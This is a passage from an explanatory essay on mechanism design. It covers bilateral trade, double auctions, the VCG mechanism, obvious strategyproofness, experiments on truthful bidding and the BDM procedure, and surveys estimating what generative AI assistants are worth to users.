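Ordinary haggling can do equally well in this case. Suppose the buyer and seller name prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a seller who values the painting at v asks for 2v/3 + 1/4 and a buyer who values it at v offers 2v/3 + 1/12, with all amounts in hundreds of dollars. If the painting is worth 30 dollars to the seller and 60 to the buyer, they name 45 and 48.33 dollars and trade at 46.67. If it is worth only 50 to the buyer, he offers 41.67 and they miss a trade worth 20 dollars.

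Myerson and Satterthwaite also consider a broker who controls all trade and wants the highest profit. The broker allows a trade only if the valuations differ by at least 1/2. A much simpler approach is to fix a price in advance and let both sides accept or refuse. The table compares the results when every valuation from 0 to 1 is equally likely:

| Arrangement | When they trade | Chance of trade | Average total gain |
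|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade with a subsidy | Buyer's valuation is higher | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Best mechanism without a subsidy | Buyer's valuation is at least 1/4 higher | 9/32 | 9/64 |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Seller's valuation is below 1/2 and buyer's is above | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Profit-maximising broker | Buyer's valuation is at least 1/2 higher | 1/8 | 1/12, of which the broker keeps half |

The fixed price is strategyproof and still achieves three-quarters of the possible gain. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee 2007) shows that a fixed price can achieve at least half the possible gain if the seller's median valuation is below the buyer's.

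The impossibility depends on the theorem's assumption that intermediate valuations are possible. Suppose the seller values the object at either 1 or 4 and the buyer at either 0 or 3. The only worthwhile trade is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, and a fixed price of 2 always achieves it. Myerson and Satterthwaite give this example but add that even a small chance of intermediate valuations restores the impossibility.

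Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption of quasi-linear utility instead. They find that efficient trade is possible if people are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can be sufficient. This matters most for large purchases such as houses.

### Giving up the least valuable trade

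*The Best of Both Worlds* (Babaioff, Cai and colleagues, 2018) explains that most later work has kept the other conditions and accepted some lost trades. With several buyers and sellers, the loss can be small.

Suppose three buyers value an item at 9, 7 and 4 dollars, and three sellers value theirs at 2, 5 and 8. Two trades are worthwhile, gaining (9 − 2) + (7 − 5) = 9 dollars in total. *Approximating the equilibrium quantity traded and welfare in large markets* (Muir and Borovkov, 2016) gives the prices that lead people to report their values honestly and still allow every worthwhile trade. In this example, the two buyers who trade pay 5 dollars each and the two sellers receive 7 dollars each, so the organiser loses 4 dollars.

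McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, avoids the loss by sometimes giving up one trade. The organiser ranks buyers from the highest bid down and sellers from the lowest ask up, and counts the worthwhile trades. The next buyer and seller in line, who are the first pair that shouldn't trade, then suggest a price halfway between their bids:

- If everyone with a worthwhile trade accepts that price, they all trade at it. In the example, the next pair are the buyer at 4 and the seller at 8. The price is 6 dollars, and both trades go ahead.
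- If somebody doesn't accept it, the organiser cancels the least valuable worthwhile trade. The remaining buyers pay the bid of the buyer who drops out, and the remaining sellers receive the ask of the seller who drops out.

If the third seller asks 5.50 dollars instead of 8, the suggested price falls to 4.75, which is too low for the seller at 5. The organiser therefore cancels the trade between the buyer at 7 and the seller at 5, which would have been worth 2 dollars. The buyer at 9 pays 7 dollars and the seller at 2 receives 5, so the organiser keeps the 2-dollar difference.

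Each trader's price always comes from people who don't trade. Traders therefore can't affect their own price, so honesty is the best choice for both buyers and sellers. The auction loses at most the least valuable worthwhile trade, and this loss shrinks as a share of all the gains as the market grows.

The organiser's share can be large, though. If three buyers bid 100, 99 and 1 dollars and three sellers ask 0, 2 and 2.50, only one trade goes ahead. The buyer pays 99 dollars and the seller receives 2, so the organiser keeps 97 dollars of the 100-dollar gain from the trade. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016) made this criticism in *SBBA* and designed a version in which the traders keep all the money. In *A dominant strategy double clock auction with estimation-based tâtonnement*, Loertscher and Mezzetti (2021) designed an auction for people who trade several units each, where honest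 bidding is still the best choice and the organiser never runs a deficit.

### Why sellers rarely use the VCG mechanism

A single seller doesn't need balanced payments, yet few sellers use the VCG mechanism to sell several items at once. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom argue that complexity can't be the whole reason, because organisers have used other auctions for packages of items, such as school milk contracts in Chile and bus routes in London.

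Their main explanation is low revenue. Suppose a government is selling two radio licences. A national phone company will pay 2 billion dollars for both but nothing for one. Two regional companies want one licence each, and each will pay 2 billion dollars for it. The VCG mechanism gives each regional company a licence. If either had stayed away, the most value the other bidders could have received would still have been 2 billion dollars, the same as they receive now. Both regional companies therefore pay nothing, and the government earns nothing from licences worth 4 billion dollars to them.

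If one of the regional companies dropped out, the government would earn 2 billion dollars, so more competition can reduce revenue. The same example leads to several ways of exploiting the mechanism:

- **Losing bidders can collude.** If a licence is worth only half a billion dollars to each regional company, the national company should win. But if both regional companies bid 2 billion, each gets a licence for nothing.
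- **One bidder can use two names.** A company that values each licence at half a billion dollars could enter as two bidders, bid 2 billion under each name, and get both licences free.
- **Companies may avoid useful mergers.** If the two regional companies merged, they would have to pay 2 billion dollars for licences they could have had free. They would merge only if this made the licences worth over 2 billion more to them.

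Honesty is still the best choice for each bidder acting alone under a single name. The proof does not cover groups of bidders or who enters the auction.

These problems can't occur if the items are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that raising the price of one never reduces demand for another. For example, if the national company would pay 1 billion dollars for each licence separately, the two regional companies would have to pay 1 billion each. But if even one bidder needs a whole package, the problems can all return, depending on the other bidders' valuations.

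Ausubel and Milgrom use the core to test whether revenue is too low. An outcome is in the core if no group made up of the seller and some bidders could all do better by trading among themselves. The zero-revenue outcome is outside the core because the government and the national company would both gain from a sale at $1 billion. Whenever the VCG outcome is outside the core, the seller earns less than in any core outcome.

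VCG prices can also look unfair. Suppose two bidders each offer 12 dollars for one of two identical items. For both items, the first offers 13 dollars and the second offers 20. Each wins one item and pays what a second item would have been worth to the other, so the first pays 8 dollars and the second pays 1. Bidders may also worry that others will use their reported valuations against them. In government sales, the public has sometimes been angry to learn how much more the winners would have paid.

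### Limited budgets

The VCG mechanism also assumes that people can bid as much as an item is worth to them. In another of Ausubel and Milgrom's examples, company A values one licence at 1 billion dollars and two at 2 billion, but can't bid more than 1.2 billion. Company B values a single licence at 0.8 billion. Company C will bid either 1.1 billion for a single licence or nothing, and A doesn't know which.

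If C bids nothing, A does best to win both licences. A can bid at most 1.2 billion for the pair, so it has to bid less than 0.4 billion for one. If it bid more, that bid plus B's 0.8 billion would exceed its bid for the pair, and the mechanism would give B a licence. If C bids 1.1 billion, A should win one licence, so it has to bid more than 0.8 billion for one.

A would pay 0.8 billion dollars in either case, which it can afford. But no single set of bids is best in both cases, so A has to guess what C will do.

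### Valuations that depend on what others know

Chung and Ely (2019) emphasise in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions* that the argument for honesty in a Vickrey auction assumes private valuations. The argument fails if Bob knows something that would change what the painting is worth to Alice.

Suppose each of them has an estimate, and the painting is worth their own estimate plus half the other's. If Alice's estimate is 60 dollars and Bob's is 40, the painting is worth 80 to Alice and 70 to Bob. The organiser can ask for both estimates, give the painting to whoever reports the higher one, and charge the winner one and a half times the loser's report. That is what the painting would be worth to the winner if their estimate were just high enough to win. Alice pays 60 dollars and gains 20.

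If Bob is honest, Alice can't do better by lying, whatever his estimate is. But if he reports 58 instead of 40 and she reports honestly, she pays 87 dollars for a painting worth 80 to her. The rule is therefore not strategyproof. Ausubel and Milgrom note that no efficient mechanism can be strategyproof in such cases, although honesty can still be best for each person as long as the others are honest.

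Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu proved in 2001 that, in general, no mechanism can be both efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible when people know more than one relevant thing.

Suppose the painting is worth 80 dollars to Alice. She may simply like it that much, while it is worth 60 dollars to Bob. Or she may like it only enough to pay 50 dollars, but have found a letter proving who painted it, which adds 30 dollars to its value for both of them. The painting is then worth 90 dollars to Bob, so he should have it.

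Alice would pay the same 80 dollars in both cases, so any given menu of prices is worth the same to her whether or not she has found the letter. At best, the organiser could make her indifferent between reporting the letter and hiding it, but no payments can do this for all her possible valuations at once.

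## Do people answer truthfully when the rules reward it?

In a second-price auction, Alice can't do better than bid the 80 dollars that the painting is worth to her. Experimenters can check whether people see this by telling each bidder what a prize is worth to them and paying the winner that amount minus the price. John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin ran such auctions in 1987 and found that people tended to bid too much, as many later experiments have also found. *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms* (Masuda, Mikami and colleagues, 2022) cites one from 1993 in which only about 27 percent of bids were honest. In another, from 2012, about four in five people didn't bid their valuation, even though they were used to bidding on eBay.

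Bidders in second-price auctions are slow to learn not to bid more than an item is worth to them, perhaps because they rarely lose money by doing so. If an item is worth 80 dollars to Alice and she bids 90, she loses money only when the highest rival bid is between 80 and 90.

Kagel, Harstad and Levin also tried an ascending clock auction. The price rises steadily, bidders drop out when they like, and the last one left wins and pays the price at which the last rival quit. In theory, choosing when to drop out is the same as choosing a sealed bid, yet people bid much closer to their true values in the clock auction.

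### Obvious strategyproofness

Li (2017) proposed an explanation in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. He called a strategy obviously dominant if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any deviation, counting all results that are still possible when the two strategies first differ. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if everyone has such a strategy.

Suppose the clock stands at 50 dollars. If Alice stays in and plans to quit at 80, at worst she wins nothing and pays nothing, the same result as quitting now. Once the price passes 80, staying in can gain her at most zero, which she can get for certain by quitting. Either way, she can decide without considering what the other bidders might do.

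In a second-price auction with sealed bids, a bidder who values the item at 80 dollars has to choose between an honest bid of 80 and a false bid of 90 before she sees her rivals' bids. If she bids 80, the worst result is that she loses and gains nothing. If she bids 90, the best result is that she wins at a very low price, say 10 dollars, and gains 70. Bidding 80 would also have won at 10 dollars, but to see that, she has to compare the two bids separately for each bid her rivals might make. Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person who can't reason case by case could recognise it as dominant.

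Bidders also need to trust the organiser less when an auction is obviously strategyproof. In a clock auction, a seller who invents rival bidders can make Alice pay more, but her best strategy is still to stay in until the price reaches 80. If the seller instead runs a sealed-bid auction and invents a bid just below hers, she would do better to bid less.

The 1987 comparison used only two groups of bidders for each format, so Li repeated it with 144 students at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds with sealed bids and half played ten with a clock. They then played ten more under an unfamiliar rule. The highest bidder won only by beating the second-highest bid by a random surcharge of up to 3 dollars, and paid the second-highest bid plus the surcharge.

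Li also tested a way of sharing out four money prizes among players in order of their priority numbers. In one version, everyone submitted a ranking of the prizes in advance. In the other, which is obviously strategyproof, players took turns picking from the prizes that were left.

| Task and measure | Rounds | Sealed bids or rankings | Clock or taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction: average gap between second-highest bid and second-highest valuation | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
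| | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with surcharge: the same gap | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prizes: games without the honest outcome | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

All these differences between formats were statistically significant. The errors with sealed bids were also large compared with the gain an honest winner could expect, which was only about 4 dollars.

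The ranking task was about as simple as a strategic problem can be, because everyone knew each prize's cash value. Yet 29 percent of the rankings were wrong, most often because the player had swapped the two best prizes. Mistakes persisted when Li raised the top prize to 15 dollars and had 404 students play once. Forty percent of games with rankings did not produce the outcome that honest play would have, compared with 8 percent of games in which players took turns.

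### What makes the clock easier?

A clock auction differs from a sealed-bid auction in several ways at once. Bidders decide as the price rises, but they also watch the price move and see their rivals drop out. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated these differences in 2022 by repeating Li's auctions with some formats in between. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, reports how much each change contributed to the total reduction in errors:

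- **Watching a clock after bidding.** People submitted sealed bids, then watched a clock rise and carry out those bids for them. This accounted for about half of the improvement.
- **Bidding on the clock.** People decided live when to quit, but couldn't see when their rivals did. This added 12 percent, which was not statistically significant.
- **Seeing rivals quit.** This accounted for almost 40 percent, although it tells bidders nothing about what the prize is worth to them.

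Nearly all the improvement came from what people saw, although Li's theory predicts that bidding on the clock should matter most, because only that change makes the auction obviously strategyproof. Watching a clock after bidding took about one round to have its effect, because people placed their first bid before they had seen the clock run.

Zhang offers a different theory of why the clock helps, in which people find the best strategy by comparing it with similar ones. Suppose you value an item at $3.50, bids must be in whole dollars, and nobody wins a tie. To compare bidding $4 with bidding $7, you have to consider what happens when the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6. To compare $4 with $3, you only have to consider a highest rival bid of $3, where bidding $4 wins the item at a profit of 50 cents. If you start with any bid and move up or down a dollar whenever that is an improvement,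 you eventually reach $4.

A clock leads people through these comparisons because at each price they decide whether to quit now or go one step further. Watching a clock carry out a sealed bid draws attention to the same steps. Zhang therefore predicts that, when two strategyproof mechanisms give the same outcomes and both allow this step-by-step improvement, people will be more honest in the one whose steps are easier to notice.

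Zhang tests this prediction only against earlier experiments by others, and proposes a new experiment. The existing results can't show whether the prediction is right, because people who watch the clock may simply be learning from seeing what happens to their bids. The theory also doesn't explain why seeing rivals quit helps so much, or why people bid too high more often than too low.

Zhang's examples show that Li's definition can misstate how hard a problem is. Suppose two players each pick a number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number plus 20 times the other's. Picking 10 is plainly best, but it isn't obviously dominant, because it could earn as little as 10 while picking 9 could earn as much as 209. In a Sudoku puzzle with a prize for the right solution, entering the solution is obviously dominant, even though finding it may be hard. Li had acknowledged this second limitation,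 noting that any multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant strategy.

### Does obvious strategyproofness help outside auctions?

In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) had 160 students work in pairs to divide 20 units under the uniform rule, which can also divide overtime among workers with different ideal hours. In the ordinary version, both students state their ideal amount. In the obviously strategyproof version, each starts with 10 units and says whether they want more or less. If one wants more and the other wants less, units move between them one at a time until either student stops the transfer.

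The obviously strategyproof version produced the honest outcome no more often than the ordinary one. People made the right choice more often at each step, but they had to make several choices, and one mistake could prevent the honest outcome. In the ordinary version, many false answers don't change the outcome. For example, if the ideal amounts are 5 and 17 units, the second person gets 15 whether they ask for 15, 17 or 20.

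A third version did much better than either. People could see each other's provisional answers and keep changing their own until time ran out. But only 24 students tried it, and the obviously strategyproof sessions took place in 2021, more than three years after the others.

Feedback can't explain everything, though. In *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler*, Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura (2026) gave five people one object each. The objects were arranged on a line, like appointment times, and people could exchange them under one of two rules. Under top trading cycles, everyone points to the owner of their favourite remaining object, and people swap when they form a closed loop. Under the Crawler, neighbours on the line swap whenever both prefer the other's object. Participants either submitted a full ranking or made their choices in stages. In all 20 situations, honesty led to the same allocation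 under both rules and both ways of choosing.

Only the Crawler in stages is obviously strategyproof, and it produced the most efficient allocations. Top trading cycles in stages did worse than top trading cycles with rankings, so splitting a decision into smaller ones doesn't by itself improve results. People learned equally often in both staged versions that they had missed an object, so this feedback can't explain why the Crawler did so much better. The success of the Crawler in stages came mainly from honest first choices, though it didn't have the highest rate of honesty from start to finish.

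Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov's 2024 experiment, which Zhang describes, also found that more honesty doesn't always bring better results. When people took turns choosing objects, 98 percent chose honestly, compared with 72 percent when they submitted rankings. In a version that isn't obviously strategyproof, people picked an object provisionally and picked again if they lost it. Only 75 percent chose honestly in that version, but participants liked the objects they ended up with just as much as those who took turns did.

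### Does explaining the rules help?

Some rules have no obviously strategyproof version. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that deferred acceptance has none unless the schools' or hospitals' priorities take a special form. Organisers who use such a rule can still try to explain why answering truthfully is safe.

One approach is to describe a participant's menu. In a second-price auction, the organiser can tell bidders that the other bids set a price and that their own bid decides only whether they buy at that price. Zhang reports that Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas tested this description in five-bidder auctions, and it made no difference to how honestly people bid. The same kind of description did increase honesty when people voted under a rule that chooses the median.

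Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, looked more closely at what people understand. They taught each of 542 people, some online and some at Cornell University, about deferred acceptance in one of five ways. Each person then played ten rounds against three computerised players for four money prizes, and then answered 18 questions testing whether they understood strategyproofness.

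| What people learned | Average score on the questions | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing about the rules | 54% | 48% |
| The usual rules, with proposals and rejections | 56% | 56% |
| How to work out their menu and what they get from it | 58% | 50% |
| A textbook definition of strategyproofness | 62% | 53% |
| That others' rankings fix their menu and they get the prize on it they rank highest | 71% | 59% |

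Knowing how the procedure works barely helped people see that honesty was safe. About three-quarters of those who learned the usual rules correctly worked out an example's result on their first try, but they scored hardly better on strategyproofness than people who had learned almost nothing. The short statement about menus worked best, perhaps because it left out the calculations.

Even so, better explanations changed behaviour much less than they changed understanding. Below a score of roughly 75 to 80 percent on the questions, people submitted honest rankings about half the time, and a higher score made little difference. Above that level, most people were honest 80 to 100 percent of the time. An explanation that raises the average score may therefore have little effect on honesty unless it takes people past the threshold.

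Organisers can also tell people that answering truthfully is in their interest. Masuda and colleagues did this in a Vickrey auction at Osaka University, where groups of three students bid for two identical items over 25 rounds. After explaining the rules, the experimenters told some students in writing that they would earn the most by bidding their valuations, whatever the others bid, and asked them to consider whether this was true. The advice raised the share of honest bids from 20.6 to 46.9 percent. It also made the allocations more efficient, especially in the early rounds.

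Some students might have followed the advice just to please the experimenters. To check, Masuda and colleagues gave the same advice in a pay-as-bid auction, where it is false. If students had only been obeying, truthful bidding should have risen about as much in both auctions, but it rose significantly more in the Vickrey auction. The advice also had a larger effect on students who had answered every question about the auction rules correctly, which suggests they could see why it was right.

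More detail can even make people less honest. Masuda and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Pablo Guillen and Hakimov in which telling people that a matching rule was strategyproof made them more honest, but explaining in detail how it worked made them less so.

### Misunderstanding or different preferences?

People also misreport when much more is at stake. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied admissions to graduate psychology programmes in Israel, which used deferred acceptance. Applicants could rank the same programme both with and without a scholarship. Some ranked it higher without the scholarship, or left the scholarship option off their list, even though the scholarship came with no obligations. Those who would have qualified for the scholarship gave up that money.

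Researchers usually can't tell whether a real applicant's ranking is honest, because they don't know what the applicant wants. This case is clearer because almost everyone would rather have the money. But it doesn't show why people turned the money down. They may have thought asking for a scholarship would hurt their chances of a place, which is false under deferred acceptance. Or they may have understood the rule and cared about something the standard model leaves out.

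People might bid more than a prize is worth to them in an auction because they enjoy winning or dislike seeing others profit. But people who enjoy winning should also stay in a clock auction too long, and they mostly don't. Li's prize game is also evidence against spite. Its four players always receive the same total amount of money, so one player's choice can change only who gets which prize, yet switching from rankings to taking turns still removed most of the errors.

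Disappointment is a harder explanation to rule out. Some economists have suggested that people avoid ranking a popular option first because they would hope for it and feel worse if they didn't get it. Applicants with little chance of a scholarship might leave it off their list for this reason. The same motive could explain why people do better when they take turns, since they can see which prizes are taken before they get their hopes up.

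The best evidence that misunderstanding causes errors comes from experiments that change what people know without changing the rules or prizes. Masuda and colleagues' advice more than doubled the rate of honest bidding, and watching a clock carry out sealed bids removed about half of the gap between the two kinds of auction. Neither affects how much people enjoy winning, so misunderstanding must explain a good part of the errors. It may not explain all of them, since more than half of the bids were still dishonest after the advice. Those bidders may not have believed the advice or may have had other reasons to ignore it.

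In the deferred acceptance experiment, people who scored well on questions about the rule were almost always honest. This also suggests that misunderstanding leads people to misreport, but the evidence is weaker. The experiment did not randomly assign understanding, so the high scorers may have been more careful people in general. They also answered the questions after playing ten rounds, so some may have learned the rule from their own honest choices. They were playing for less than 10 dollars in total, which is unlikely to cause the disappointment people feel when they miss a place at graduate school.

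## How can one person's willingness to pay be measured without a market?

In a second-price auction, Alice's rivals set the price she pays. A researcher who wants to know what a mug is worth to Alice, without other bidders, can draw the price at random instead. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a procedure of this kind in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) to estimate the utility people get from money and other goods. Researchers now use it mostly to measure willingness to pay, the most someone would give for something.

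### A random price in place of rivals

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure has three steps:

1. Alice states the highest price she would pay for the mug.
2. The experimenter draws a price at random.
3. If the drawn price is no higher than the one Alice stated, she buys the mug at the drawn price. Otherwise she gets nothing and pays nothing.

The amount she states affects whether she buys but not the price, so she does best to be honest, as she would with a posted price.

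Suppose the mug is worth 6 dollars to her, and the drawn price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 dollars. If she states a price of s dollars, her average gain is

(6s − s²/2)/10 = 1.80 − (s − 6)²/20.

| Stated price | Chance of buying | Average price if she buys | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 40% | $2.00 | $1.60 |
| $5 | 50% | $2.50 | $1.75 |
| $6 | 60% | $3.00 | $1.80 |
| $8 | 80% | $4.00 | $1.60 |
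| $10 | 100% | $5.00 | $1.00 |

Alice does best by stating her true value, but she loses little if she doesn't. If she states 4 dollars instead of 6, her mistake matters only when the drawn price is between 4 and 6. That happens one time in five, and she then loses a dollar on average, so her expected loss is 20 cents. If she is off by only a dollar, her expected loss is 5 cents. She therefore has little reason to think hard about the mug if doing so takes any effort.

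The experimenter can raise the penalty for misstating a valuation by drawing prices from a narrower range. With prices between 4 and 8 dollars, stating 4 costs Alice 50 cents instead of 20. But if the mug were worth 9 dollars to her, stating any amount from 8 dollars up would have the same result, so she would have no incentive to give an exact answer. The experimenter therefore needs a rough idea of her valuation beforehand to choose a good range.

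The procedure also works for sellers. If Alice already owns the mug, she states the lowest price she would accept and sells at the drawn price if it is at least that high.

### Price lists and single offers

A price list asks a series of yes-or-no questions. Alice sees a row for each whole-dollar price from 1 to 10 dollars and says whether she would buy the mug at that price. The experimenter then picks one row at random and carries out her answer. Only that answer counts, so she should treat each row as if it were the only one. If she says yes up to 6 dollars and no from 7, her valuation lies between 6 and 7 dollars.

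A simpler method is to offer each person the item at a single price. If Alice buys the mug for 5 dollars, she reveals only that it is worth at least 5 dollars to her. But a researcher who offers different people different prices can estimate what share would buy at each price.

A single offer is easier to understand than the 1964 Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. Drichoutis and Nayga (2020) point out in *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load* that the procedure isn't obviously strategyproof. As in a sealed-bid second-price auction, Alice has to reason case by case to see that honesty is best. With a single offer, she only has to decide whether she wants the mug at that price.

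To save money, researchers often carry out the offers for only a few participants chosen at random. Answering truthfully is still the best strategy, but the incentive to do so is weaker. If one participant in 200 is chosen, an answer that would lose a chosen participant 10 dollars costs only 5 cents on average.

### A card worth two dollars

A researcher can't tell whether the price someone states for a mug is right. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, therefore tested the procedure with a card that the experimenter would redeem for 2 dollars. They gave the card to students and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. If the student's price was no higher than a random one, the student received the random price. Otherwise the student redeemed the card. The right answer was 2 dollars.

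Drichoutis and Nayga report that only 16.7 percent of the students asked for a price within 5 cents of the correct one. Practice helped only a little. According to *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014), 69 percent still missed after feedback and a second try. The students mostly asked too much, and they asked for more when the random price could go higher.

Cason and Plott concluded that some students had mistaken the task for a first-price auction, in which the lowest offer wins and the seller receives the price they asked for. Some students' statements about what they should receive fitted this explanation. In such an auction, a seller should ask for more than the card is worth. The best price to ask is 3 dollars if the random price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4 dollars, and 5 dollars if it can go up to 8. The misunderstanding would explain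 why students asked too much and why the range affected their answers. Under the actual rules, asking 3 dollars when prices go up to 4 costs only 12.5 cents on average, so a student might not notice the mistake.

If nobody had known the card's true value, a researcher might have concluded that owning it made the students value it more, or that their preferences depended on the range of prices. Cason and Plott argued that what looks like an unusual preference may be a mistake about the rules. *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* also reports that the highest possible price influences what sellers ask. Studies that allowed prices far above what any real buyer would consider may therefore have given biased estimates.

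In *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the errors but questioned the explanation that people price the card badly because they think they are in a first-price auction. If that were the reason, people should do well in an actual first-price auction. Bull and colleagues tested this and found that the misunderstanding that fitted the card task couldn't also explain what people did in closely related tasks. People treated the two tasks as the same even when they saw them together and were warned that the rules differed. In a working-paper version, Bull and colleagues concluded that people must have had at least some other misconceptions.

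Drichoutis and Nayga ran a similar test with 269 students in Athens. Each student had a card worth 5 euros, and the random price ranged from 0 to 8 euros. Half the students would receive the random price if they sold, so their best asking price was 5 euros. The others would receive their own asking price, so their best was 6.50 euros. While deciding, students also had to remember either one letter or six.

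Drichoutis and Nayga found no sign that students confused the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak task with the first-price task. Having to remember six letters made students' answers in the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak task look more like random choices but hardly changed their answers in the first-price task. It had little effect on students who did well on a reasoning test.

The errors are therefore better established than their cause, and the cause matters for correcting them. If everyone made the first-price mistake, a researcher could work backwards from the stated prices to the valuations, but couldn't do so if the answers were random.

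### Why sellers ask for more than buyers offer

Even people who understand the rules tend to ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to half of a group of students. The median owner wanted about $5.25 for a mug, while the median student without one would pay less than $3.

A gap can be rational when a lot is at stake, because people can't pay more than they have but can ask for any amount to give up something important. This effect should be tiny for a mug. One psychological explanation is that people feel the loss of a mug more strongly than the gain of one, which economists call an endowment effect. Cason and Plott's results suggested another explanation, that owners may ask too much because they misunderstand the procedure.

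*Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* tested the second explanation with a price list. The experimenters checked whether people could correctly price an item with a known money value and work out what their choices would earn them. The gap remained even among those who did both. Misunderstanding may enlarge the gap in some experiments, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

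This makes it harder to say what the mug is worth to Alice. If she would pay 3 dollars to get it but accept no less than 5 to give it up, both answers may be honest. A researcher has to decide which amount is relevant to the question being studied.

### Answers with nothing at stake

Surveys often ask people what they would pay for something without charging them. Hypothetical bias is the difference between their answers and what they pay when the payment is real. In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet reviewed experiments on this bias and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average. A 2005 meta-analysis by James Murphy and colleagues covered 28 studies that used the same method to measure hypothetical and real willingness to pay. The median ratio of hypothetical to real was only 1.35, so someone who would pay 10 dollars might say 13.50. A few studies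 found much larger gaps, which raise the average.

Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that survey respondents' incentives depend on what they think will happen to their answers. If respondents believe nobody will act on their answers, no answer serves them better than any other, and economic theory can't predict what they will say. They have an incentive to choose one answer over another only if the survey is consequential, meaning they think their answers might influence a decision they care about. Even then, the incentive may not be to answer honestly.

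Suppose a council asks residents whether it should build a swimming pool and charge every household 40 dollars in tax. The more residents say yes, the more likely the council is to build it. A resident who values the pool at 60 dollars should say yes, and one who values it at 20 should say no. Nobody gains by lying, because the question works like a vote between two options.

If the council instead asks whether residents would donate 40 dollars, both may say yes, because their answers make the pool more likely and they can decide later not to donate. Similarly, people who say they would buy a new product encourage a company to launch it, but they don't have to buy it when it appears. Residents may also exaggerate if the council asks for the most they would pay. If the council goes by the average answer and the tax will be 40 dollars whatever people say, the resident who values the pool at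 60 can help get it built by claiming to value it at 1,000.

### What free digital goods are worth

Many digital goods are free, so sales reveal little about their value to users. In 2019, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers proposed measuring that value by making single offers to large numbers of people. They asked Facebook users whether they would give up Facebook for a month in exchange for a stated sum, and promised to carry out the choices of one in 200 participants. The median user wanted about 48 dollars in 2016 and 38 in 2017. In slides on the method, Collis argues that giving people a reason to be honest makes hypothetical bias less of a concern.

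In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to AI assistants. They asked Americans who used these tools whether they would give up access to all of them for a month, "starting tomorrow morning", in return for money. Each person saw just one of seven amounts between 1 and 500 dollars. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers to estimate how many people would refuse at each price.

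| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average amount needed to give up AI for a month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median amount | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Estimated US users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total value to users, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The paper's text also gives the 2025 median as 2.27 dollars. On either figure, most users would have accepted less than the price of a sandwich to give up AI for a month, while a minority wanted hundreds of dollars.

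The average depends heavily on this minority, the 12 percent of people who refused even 500 dollars. It is calculated as the area under the fitted curve up to that amount. If they would also have refused 1,000 dollars, extending the curve to 1,000 would add 60 dollars to the average. The estimate therefore depends on the chosen cutoff as well as on people's answers.

Collis and Brynjolfsson had earlier estimated that generative AI was worth 97 billion dollars to American users in 2024, in a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The most recent survey, described in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, put the figure at 183 billion in July 2026. The total has grown since March because the number of users increased, while the average value per user fell slightly.

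None of the offers in the 2025 and March 2026 surveys appears to have been real. The questionnaire doesn't promise to pay anyone or to check that they stop using AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues list hypothetical bias among the limitations. It isn't clear which way the bias would go. Some people might refuse 50 dollars in a survey but take it if offered real cash. Others might agree to give up AI for a month for 10 dollars because nobody would make them do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any bias is likely to be present in every wave, which makes the changes over time more informative than the totals.

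The totals also measure what users would accept to give up AI, not what they would pay for it. The researchers asked for selling prices because respondents already had access, and selling prices tend to be higher than buying prices.

### Paying for access and paying for behaviour

Even a perfect measure of what access is worth would reveal little about how people want an AI system to behave. Suppose Alice wants short, blunt answers and Bob wants patient encouragement. If each would need 100 dollars to give up AI for a month, their survey answers would be identical. The survey question compares having AI with having none, but a developer choosing between two versions of a model needs to know how much better one is than the other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuations between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

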